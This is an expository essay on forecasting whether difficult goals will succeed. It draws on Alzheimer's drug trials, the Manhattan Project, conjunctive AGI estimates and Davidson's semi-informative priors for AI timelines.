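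In *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, Guth (2026) classified 497 phase 2 and phase 3 trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026. Of these, 153 (31%) targeted amyloid. The share was much higher among expensive trials, with 11 of the 12 largest targeting amyloid. *Machine learning to promote translational research* puts private spending on Alzheimer's trials at $42.5 billion over 25 years, which covers all kinds of drugs, not only those targeting amyloid, and excludes earlier laboratory work.

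The usual failure rate, 99.6%, also needs care. It comes from *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, a 2014 analysis of registered trials. Of the 244 compounds that companies tested between 2002 and 2012, regulators approved one. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* identifies it as memantine, which does not target amyloid. Guth applies the figure to disease-modifying drugs, which are meant to change the course of the disease, but memantine only treats symptoms. *The "rights" of precision drug development for Alzheimer's disease* gave the failure rate for disease-modifying drugs in 2019 as 100%.

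Guth argues that institutional pressures, more than the difficulty of the science, kept companies investing in amyloid after repeated failures. Before each of the 12 largest trials began, journals had published other explanations of the disease, involving inflammation, infection or metabolism. Companies kept testing drugs that block an enzyme involved in making amyloid even after researchers had warned that the brain needs the enzyme. Guth blames regulators who favoured familiar measures of success, grant reviewers who had built their careers on amyloid, and companies reluctant to write off what they had spent.

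If those pressures kept money away from an approach that works, the crowding delayed treatment, but none of the neglected approaches has worked so far. Almost all of the other 344 trials in Guth's data also failed, and Guth concludes that the choice of target can't be the only problem. Recent large trials of drugs aimed at inflammation and metabolism failed too, including one of semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. If companies had tested these ideas ten years earlier, they could have ruled some of them out and moved on sooner, but nobody can yet say whether the lost time postponed an effective drug.

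The amyloid route has also produced the only drugs shown to slow the disease. The FDA approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months and donanemab by 29%. Patients on lecanemab lost about 1.2 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, instead of about 1.7.

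Researchers dispute whether patients would notice the difference. A 2026 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 17 trials with more than 20,000 participants and called the effects of anti-amyloid antibodies "absent or trivial". Bernath and colleagues reply that 15 of those trials tested earlier drugs that had failed, several of which targeted single amyloid molecules and did not clear plaques. They argue that averaging these with the two successful drugs obscures the effect of those two. That is a fair objection to judging the two drugs by the review, but it doesn't make their effect any larger. Guth argues against the approved drugs by citing a calculation that even a drug that stopped the disease completely would fall short of the usual threshold for a meaningful benefit in mild dementia. But the calculation suggests that the threshold is too demanding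 for trials of this length.

Timing may matter more than the choice of target. Amyloid starts to build up as much as 25 years before symptoms. The antibody gantenerumab failed in people who already had symptoms, but it may have delayed symptoms in a small group with inherited Alzheimer's who took it for an average of eight years. Larger prevention trials are under way. If they succeed, it will mean that many earlier trials tested a sound approach too late in the disease.

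### Counting attempts and counting approaches

To measure how widely a field has searched, a forecaster should count different approaches, not projects. In the worked example, each approach had a 5% chance of being sound, so 60 different approaches gave a 95% chance of at least one success. If rivals run 60 projects but cover only 20 approaches, the chance falls to 64%. Sixty failures are then weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because 40 of them repeated an approach and may have added almost no information.

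We can estimate the overlap from trial registers. Two trials picked at random from Guth's 497 have about a 20% chance of falling into the same one of his nine categories, the same chance as if the trials were split equally among five. One category contains a mixture of 118 unusual trials. If each of those tested something different, the chance falls to about 15%, equivalent to seven equal categories. Weighting the trials by size would probably show less variety, since amyloid drugs dominated the largest ones.

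But projects within one approach are rarely exact copies. A forecaster who counted all the amyloid antibodies as a single attempt would have dismissed them before lecanemab, which targeted a different form of amyloid than several of the antibodies that had failed.

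## If many routes could work, do dead ends matter?

Dead ends can matter even when a field is trying many routes and needs only one to work, because each route has several steps and a failure at any necessary step can stop it. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the necessary steps usually get a low chance of success, while those who count the alternative routes usually get a high one.

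### The case for counting routes

In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that a goal fails only if every route to it fails. Critics of a technology, in Gwern's view, tend to examine one way of building it, find a step that will probably fail, and conclude that the technology won't arrive. They may be right about that design, but engineers can replace the faulty part, do without it or start again with a different one. A critic of the Wright brothers could have said correctly that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but people now fly in balloons, jets and helicopters.

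Gwern allows two exceptions. One is a physical limit, as in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. If the information in a brain disappears within hours of death, no later invention can restore it. The other is a very hard step that nobody can avoid. Gwern compares two ways of producing heavily optimised human genomes. Iterated embryo selection would breed many generations of cells in a laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back, and there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, and chemists have several methods of joining its units. Gwern therefore bets on synthesis, although embryo selection has a considerable head start.

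Most of Gwern's historical examples are technologies that succeeded, so they carry the same survivorship bias as the stories about Edison. The argument also doesn't address timing. Inventors may eventually find a way around any obstacle, but a forecast that a technology will arrive by 2043 is wrong if no route succeeds until 2044.

### A chain of ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the opposite method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took "human cost or less" to mean less than $25 an hour and listed ten steps that would have to happen. Each percentage below is the chance that a step happens by 2043 if the steps above it succeed.

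| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
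| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would succeed only if better software and hardware together surpassed the cost efficiency of computing in 2023, or the efficiency of the human brain, by a factor of at least 100,000.

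"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that almost any list of ten uncertain steps will produce low odds, but defends its own list on two points. First, the steps are general. The 60% for algorithms covers every kind of algorithm that researchers might find, and the only firm technical assumption is that the AI will run on transistor chips made in very expensive factories. Second, the percentages are conditional. For example, the 46% for chips and electricity assumes that companies would build factories and power plants much faster than in 2023 if AGI were within reach.

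Events since 2023 mainly affect the steps on algorithms, the speed of learning and the supply of chips. AI systems have improved greatly at mathematics and programming, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success. Sanders had expected this method to work quickly where a computer can simulate the task and check the result, as in the board game Go, and much more slowly in the physical world. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which he said were learning more slowly than teenagers. Waymo has since published crash data for its driverless cars that count against the most pessimistic view, although the cars operate only in limited areas. Companies have also greatly increased their spending on data centres. The other steps have changed less. If the risk of a derailing war was spread evenly over twenty years, the 70% chance of avoiding one should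 now be about 74%.

Even if we now treat the first three steps as certain, multiplying the probabilities of the other seven still gives only 10%. Whether the forecast is far too low therefore depends largely on whether those probabilities should be multiplied together.

### Are the steps really separate?

In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required several things to go well at once when one could make up for another. Suppose success depends on five independent quantities that each follow a bell curve, and only their sum has to be above average. The chance of success is 50%. A forecaster who required all five to be above average would multiply five 50% chances and get about 3%.

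Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities, but that does not answer this objection, because the mistake is requiring all five quantities in the example to be high. The fifth still has a 50% chance of being high when the other four are, so the product remains 3%.

Several of the ten steps can compensate for one another in this way. Running costs depend on both chips and software, so a large improvement in one could make up for a small improvement in the other. Christiano thought that sufficiently powerful AI could do physical work with existing robots, while weaker AI would need much better ones. Sanders doubted that existing robots were good enough, arguing that plenty of people would operate them remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any companies hire people to do this. This is good evidence that a human-level mind in an existing robot would not be enough,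 but Christiano was thinking of AI above that level.

They also disagreed about the 70% for war. Christiano said that it was an adjustment for one thing that might slow progress, rather than a separate event, and that a fair list would also include things that might speed progress up. Sanders answered that it was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043. That is a legitimate probability, but it depends on the earlier steps. A five-year interruption would push AGI past 2043 if it were otherwise due in 2042, but not if it were due in 2032. Sanders acknowledged this, and said that his odds of delay were high because he expected AGI, if it came at all, to come near the deadline. He and Christiano agreed that their largest disagreement was probably about how much AI would speed up its own improvement.

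Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, makes a more general criticism in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of under 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Passing the early stages had shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. In the same way, good robots would probably be easier to build in a world that already has cheap and capable AI.

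One bad forecast does not prove that the method usually fails, and multiplying conditional probabilities is correct when every step is necessary. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had ridiculed, agrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method. Christiano said that a good record on past technologies would outweigh his theoretical doubts, but neither he nor Sanders offered such a record.

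*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that counting routes can also make success look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. If the true figure is 1% each, the chance is under 10%. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, and a longer list of routes makes the error larger.

### Routes with steps in common

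Suppose a route has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success. The route works 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. With five such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 43%.

Now suppose that three of the ten steps are the same in all five routes. Those three succeed together 0.8³ of the time, and at least one route must then complete its remaining seven steps:

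0.8³ × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁷)⁵] ≈ 35%.

The table extends the calculation to other numbers of shared steps and to twenty routes.

| Steps shared by all routes | One route | Five routes | Twenty routes | Ceiling, however many routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 43% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 11% | 41% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 11% | 35% | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

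With five routes, sharing three steps makes only a modest difference. With twenty, it cuts the chance that at least one works from 90% to 51%, and further routes add almost nothing. Which method is closer to the truth therefore depends on how correlated the routes are. Gwern's way of counting is right if the routes share no steps, and a single chain of probabilities is enough if they share every step.

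Routes can be correlated even if they share no steps. In Wu's model, all approaches to a problem share its unknown difficulty. If each of five routes has a 20% chance of working when the problem is easy and a 1.5% chance when it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely, a single route again works about 11% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five works is 37%, compared with 43% if the routes were independent.

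The calculation so far assumes that each route succeeds or fails as a whole. Gwern's argument is stronger than this suggests, because engineers can also replace a single failed part. Two complete, independent routes of ten steps give only a 20% chance of success. If engineers instead have two independent methods for each step and can combine them freely, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain 66% of the time. If three of the steps have only one method, the chain's chance of success falls to 38%. A forecaster should therefore count alternatives for each step as well as complete designs, and pay most attention to steps that have no alternative.

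### Parallel routes to the atomic bomb

One of Gwern's examples is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A bomb needed either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of the natural metal. In 1942, officials backed five approaches: three ways of enriching uranium and two kinds of plutonium reactor.

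They backed all five mainly because of time. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a May 1942 letter from James Conant, one of the project's leaders. He wrote that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make one take six months or a year longer than another. Anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

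Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending on each route up to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Route | Spending | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium by gaseous diffusion | $512 million | The plant ran late, then supplied partly enriched uranium |
| Uranium by electromagnetic separation | $478 million | It did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Uranium by thermal diffusion | $16 million | Leaders rejected it at first and added it in 1944 |
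| Uranium by centrifuge | Not listed separately | Officials cancelled the plant in 1942 |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors | $390 million | It fuelled the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water, for a different reactor | $27 million | It served as a backup and saw little use |

By the spring of 1944 the project was close to failure on both materials. The plutonium from the first production-type reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so it would go off too early in the planned "gun" bomb, which fired one piece of material into another. The gun design could still work with uranium, but none of the uranium plants was enriching enough of it.

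The Manhattan Project's leaders got past dead ends by changing parts of their routes to a bomb. They moved most of the bomb laboratory's staff to implosion, a design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives, which a small group had been studying as a backup. They also combined the uranium enrichment methods, which they had treated as rivals. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, suggested using thermal diffusion for a slight first enrichment. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The plants could be used in sequence because all three produced the same material, enriched to different levels. The thermal diffusion plant, which leaders had once judged unpromising, cost less than 1% of the project's total spending.

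The cost of the duplication depends on which route one considers unnecessary. The whole project cost $1.89 billion, and Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% went on producing the bomb materials. If leaders had known that uranium would work, they could have saved about $417 million (22% of the total) on plutonium and heavy water. They could instead have saved the $1 billion they spent on the three uranium plants if they had known that plutonium would work. The plutonium device exploded on 16 July 1945 and the uranium bomb three weeks later. Either route alone might have produced a weapon that summer, but in early 1944 nobody could have known which one to abandon.

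The routes also shared a risk that building more plants would not have removed. In October 1942 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked how accurately scientists knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. If the true amount had been ten times larger, every plant would have needed far longer to make enough.

### When a second route pays

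Nelson cited the bomb project when he argued for parallel development, and in 1961 he used the fighter aircraft example to ask how many prototypes to build. As Scherer explains, Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month sooner. The table is based on Nelson's figures.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected time | Expected development cost | Cost including delay |
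|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 months | $90.0 million | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 50.8 months | $88.0 million | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 46.5 months | $90.8 million | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 43.9 months | $96.5 million | $140.4 million |
| 5 | 42.3 months | $103.9 million | $146.2 million |

Three prototypes are best at that price. Two are enough if a month is worth less than about $650,000, and a fourth is worth building if a month is worth more than about $2.2 million. Scherer objects that a month should be valued by the benefits people lose while they wait, which can vary over time. He also finds that the more valuable the result, the more routes it makes sense to try at once.

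Nelson's figures assume that the designs succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all use the same new engine, which has a 50% chance of being good, and that each airframe has an 80% chance. One prototype still has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, but adding a second raises that chance to only 48%, compared with 64% for independent designs. The second prototype adds $6 million to the expected cost and saves 2.4 months, so if each month saved is worth $1 million, it is no longer worth building.

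Parallel work also has to produce useful information while it is still cheap. Nelson recommended it where early development can greatly reduce uncertainty, so that managers can drop the weaker designs before paying for full development. The Manhattan Project's leaders instead skipped the pilot stage and built full-size plants while research was still under way, which explains much of the project's expense. Lenfle suggests that with more time they would probably have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would then have taken years longer.

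### What a shared step does to the date

A technology arrives when the first route succeeds, so a dead end delays the expected arrival most when there are few other routes. Suppose each route has a constant hazard rate and would take 40 years on average. With five independent routes, the first success comes after 8 years on average, and with twenty it comes after 2 years. If one of the five turns out to be a dead end, the expected wait rises from 8 years to 10. If one of only two routes is a dead end, it rises from 20 years to 40.

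Suppose every route also needs one shared step, such as a new material or a way to test the result, and this step takes another 10 years on average. People may be able to work on it from the beginning, or they may have to wait until a route succeeds.

| Independent routes | No shared step | Shared step worked on from the start | Shared step only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 42 years | 50 years |
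| 5 | 8 years | 13.6 years | 18 years |
| 20 | 2 years | 10.3 years | 12 years |

The shared step hardly matters with one route if work on it starts early, but with twenty routes it accounts for most of the wait, and adding more cannot bring the average below 10 years. Finding a second, equally good method for the shared step would halve its average time to 5 years. With five routes and an early start, that would cut the total wait from 13.6 years to 9.9, a larger reduction than adding fifteen more routes would achieve. If the shared step has only one method and that method is a dead end, the technology never arrives, however many routes lead up to it.

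## What does a long record of failure say about the chance of success next year?

Forecasters often can't list the routes to a technology or the steps in each one. They may know only how many years people have tried and failed. If the hazard rate were known and constant, that record wouldn't change their forecast for next year. But when nobody knows the rate, each failed year makes a low rate more likely. How far a forecaster should lower the estimate depends on what they believed at the start.

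### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures.

Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, but nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* trials all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average over all values of *p* is

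∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same formula, the chance that *n* + 1 trials all fail is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing 1/(*n* + 2) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next trial fails when the first *n* have failed, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

1/(*n* + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes. The chance that the next *s* trials all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *s* + 1).

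Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to human-level AI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. People usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without achieving this. Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance (1 − 65/81) by the end of 2036.

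Davidson made this calculation mainly to show its flaws. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. Changing the length from one year to two lowers the chance of success within ten years to 83%, while changing it to one month raises the chance to 99%.

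### Lindy's law

If the length of a trial is arbitrary, a forecaster can let it shrink to nothing. The unknown chance *p* then becomes an unknown hazard rate λ, and the chance of no success in *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). Treating all rates as equally likely and adding up over them gives

∫₀^∞ *e*^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/*t*.

For *t* + *s* years, the same sum is 1/(*t* + *s*). The chance of no success in the next *s* years, after *t* years without one, is the ratio of the two:

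*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, which is Lindy's law. A search that has failed for 64 years has an even chance of failing for at least 64 more.

Laplace's rule with yearly trials is Lindy's law with one year added to the top and bottom of the fraction. After 64 failed years, the chance of failing for another 16 is 80.0% under Lindy's law and 80.2% under Laplace's rule. With monthly trials the added time is one month, so Lindy's law is Laplace's rule with infinitely short trials. The two differ much only near the start. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives even odds on the first trial, while Lindy's law implies immediate success, which is absurd.

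Under Lindy's law, the chance of success in the next year after *t* years of failure is about 1/*t*, so it halves each time the record of failure doubles. The distribution of waiting times has a tail heavy enough that the average further wait is infinite.

Lindy's law works badly when a forecaster has relevant information beyond the record. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Someone who used the law would expect it to last about another month, but most buildings last for decades. The law becomes reasonable only once a wait has lasted much longer than anyone would have expected at the start, because by then the wait is the main evidence about how hard the problem is.

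### Counting effort instead of years

A year of work by ten thousand people is a larger trial than a year of work by ten, so Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, measures attempts by the resources spent on them. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the problem completely.

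His method is for one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can guess to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling an old conjecture about prime numbers. As a rough test, no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*. Proofreading a book fails this test, because people have proofread many books and can estimate the work.

Someone this ignorant should spread their belief about *D* widely over orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt simplifies by spreading it evenly between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is then

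ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

so each doubling of total spending adds the same amount.

Suppose solving a problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, a range of about twenty doublings. If success is equally likely in each doubling, each adds 5 percentage points to the total chance of success. The first $1 billion covers half the doublings, so it has a 50% chance of being enough. If it isn't, the cost lies between $1 billion and $1 trillion, a range of about ten doublings, and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success.

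| Spent so far without success | Chance that doubling the total succeeds | Same chance under Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 50% |
| $100 billion | 30% | 50% |

Failure therefore makes the next doubling of spending more likely to succeed, although each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. If people have spent *z* dollars without success and the upper limit is *y*, the chance that the next dollar brings success is 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). This chance falls until spending reaches about 37% of the upper limit, then rises because the limit is close.

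Lindy's law, applied to money, gives the next dollar a 1/*z* chance of success, where *z* is the amount already spent. This matches Cotton-Barratt's formula only when the upper limit, *y*, is about 2.7 times *z*. For a problem of truly unknown scale, an upper limit that low is very optimistic. After the first $1 billion in the example, the next dollar is seven times as likely to succeed under Lindy's law as under Cotton-Barratt's method.

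A forecaster who measures effort should also expect more from a year when cumulative spending is growing faster. A field with a steady budget takes as long as its whole history to double its cumulative spending, so after 64 years, another 16 add only about a third of a doubling. If cumulative spending grows by 10% a year, it doubles about every seven years, and the same 16 years add more than two doublings.

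Cotton-Barratt lists several cases in which the method fails. Belief can't be spread evenly over an unlimited range, and some problems turn out to be impossible. If part of the work is routine and has a known cost, *D* must be higher than that cost and may well be close to it. If a slow method is sure to work, many of the possible values of *D* cluster at its cost. People can also often see that success is not close. The formula gives another $100 spent today a small chance of finishing a fusion reactor, though nobody believes it could.

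He replies that he wants to compare the value of funding different problems, and that the very near future matters little for this. That is a reasonable defence for a funder, but not for someone forecasting the chance of success next year. Treating all resources as interchangeable is also a problem for forecasts, because the model counts money spent on a dead end towards *D*, although no budget can make a dead end work.

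### The record in mathematics

These rules are for forecasters who have no similar problems to learn from. Mathematics has well over a hundred famous conjectures with known dates, some solved and some still open. One open problem, P versus NP, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling it by 2024. But a sample of solved problems leaves out the ones that are taking longest.

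Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open problems as well. They took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 solved and 84 open. A constant rate of 0.01 a year fitted the data reasonably well, which means an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a similar analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal counted each open conjecture as a wait of at least its present age. This gave a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of a conjecture being resolved each year.

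If the rate really is constant, a conjecture's age does not help predict whether it will be solved next year. Under Lindy's law, a conjecture that has been open for ten years has a 9% chance of being solved in the next year, and one that has been open for 300 years has a 0.3% chance. The two studies imply a chance of between 0.6% and 1% for both. Lindy's law therefore greatly overestimates the chance for young conjectures, and possibly underestimates it for very old ones.

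But the evidence for a constant rate is weak. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year. At that pace, mathematicians stated about one-fiftieth as many conjectures per year two centuries ago as they do now, so few conjectures are old enough to show a very long wait. Such waits would look rare in the data even if their true distribution had a heavy tail. Three other distributions fitted about equally well, and Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data to choose between them.

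A constant rate could also result from two opposite trends. The easier conjectures get solved and leave the list, which should lower the rate among the older ones. Meanwhile, the number of mathematicians has grown, which should raise it.

Both studies depend on which conjectures people remember, which can bias the estimated rate in either direction. Bergal points out that people may remember an old conjecture more readily if somebody solved it, which makes the rate look too high, but they may also remember the hardest ones best, which makes it look too low. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list omits many conjectures that mathematicians solved within a few years or decades, before they became famous. AI systems can now prove open conjectures too, so even an accurate historical rate may be out of date.

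Hisano and Sornette finished by estimating a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They say that this estimate also allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41% is exactly what a constant rate of 0.01 a year gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At a constant rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11%. Lindy's law would have given 23%, and Bergal's half-life 7%. All of these estimates put the chance of a solution below 50%, and nobody had solved the problem by the end of 2024.

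### Combining a starting estimate with failures

A forecaster can use evidence from similar problems to set a starting estimate and then lower it as failures accumulate. Davidson's method, which he calls a semi-informative prior, does this with four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance, judged in advance, that the very first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
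- The start date determines when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition determines what counts as one trial.

The forecaster begins as if they had already seen *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

*v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

For human-level AI, Davidson's central estimate of *f* was 1/300, with one virtual success, yearly trials and a start in 1956. When *v* is 1, there is an even chance of success within the first 1/*f* − 1 trials, so these inputs imply that someone in 1956 should have expected a median wait of 299 years. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of success at some point from 2021 to 2036 was

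16 / (299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4.2%.

The table shows how much the 64 failures lower the forecast for different values of *f*.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance in 2021–36, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A long record of failure greatly lowers an optimist's forecast but barely changes a pessimist's. Someone who gave human-level AI a 1.5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would probably take about a thousand years, because the decades of failure alone could not justify so low a forecast.

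How much a record of failure should raise the chance that the goal is impossible also depends on the first-trial probability, *f*. Suppose someone in 1956 gave impossibility a 20% chance. If their *f* was 1/300 on the assumption that the goal was possible, 64 failures should raise the chance of impossibility only to 23%. If it was 1/10, they should raise it to 67%. Davidson considers such a large shift implausible and takes it as a reason to prefer a low *f*.

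The choice of *v*, the number of virtual successes, matters less, within limits. If *f* is 1/100 and fifty trials fail, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. At an *f* of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success and 4.2% with one.

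### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Because *f* affects the result most, the method's value depends mostly on how well forecasters can choose it. Davidson used four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | What he inferred about *f* |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one |
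| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or the method would predict too many successes |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1/170, from Bergal's half-life |

Davidson thought the group of ambitious technologies was the most relevant. It contains 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, but he chose them because they succeeded. In his cautious estimate, he tried to correct for this survivorship bias by assuming that a field has only a 25% chance of reaching such a goal in a century. Of the four groups, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but solving one has little in common with building human-level AI. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and said that others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

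The start date of the count raises a similar problem. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC, which would add nearly 7,000 failures and cut the forecast for 2036 to 0.2%. But a year in ancient Egypt involved far less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast fell from 4.2% to about 3%.

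### Trials measured in research and computation

In Davidson's second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while the effective number of researchers in the United States as a whole had grown by 4.3%. A field that grows by 11% a year gets through about 2.5 times as many trials as one that grows by 4.3%. If the value of 1/300 suits an ordinary field, each year of AI research should therefore count as 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159, the 16 years to 2036 become about 40, and the chance of success by then is

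40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%.

The faster growth adds both past failures and future trials. With such a low first-trial probability, the extra failures lower the forecast by less than the extra trials raise it, so the forecast still rises.

Davidson's third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He starts the count at the amount $1 would buy in 1956. By 2020, computation had become about 100 billion times cheaper, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3. Together, these changes amount to about 59 doublings of the starting computation.

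To convert doublings of computation into research effort, he used progress on an image recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation. Total research effort had roughly doubled over the same period, so he counted five doublings of computation as one doubling of research. This gave a 7% chance of human-level AI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Other estimates, based on the computation in human brains and in evolution, were higher, and his average was 15%.

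| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last row is less reliable than the others because the exchange rate between research and computation comes from a single test of image recognition. But the calendar-year version has a worse flaw for a fast-growing field, since it gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020.

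### The 2021 forecast and what came after

Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and put the other 10% on human-level AI being impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that had made success by 2020 look likely. His central estimates were an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, he considered anything from 1% to 18% reasonable.

He also recalculated the central estimate for 2036, assuming human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained. AI did not meet his definition by then, so a forecaster who used only his method would now be more pessimistic than in 2021.

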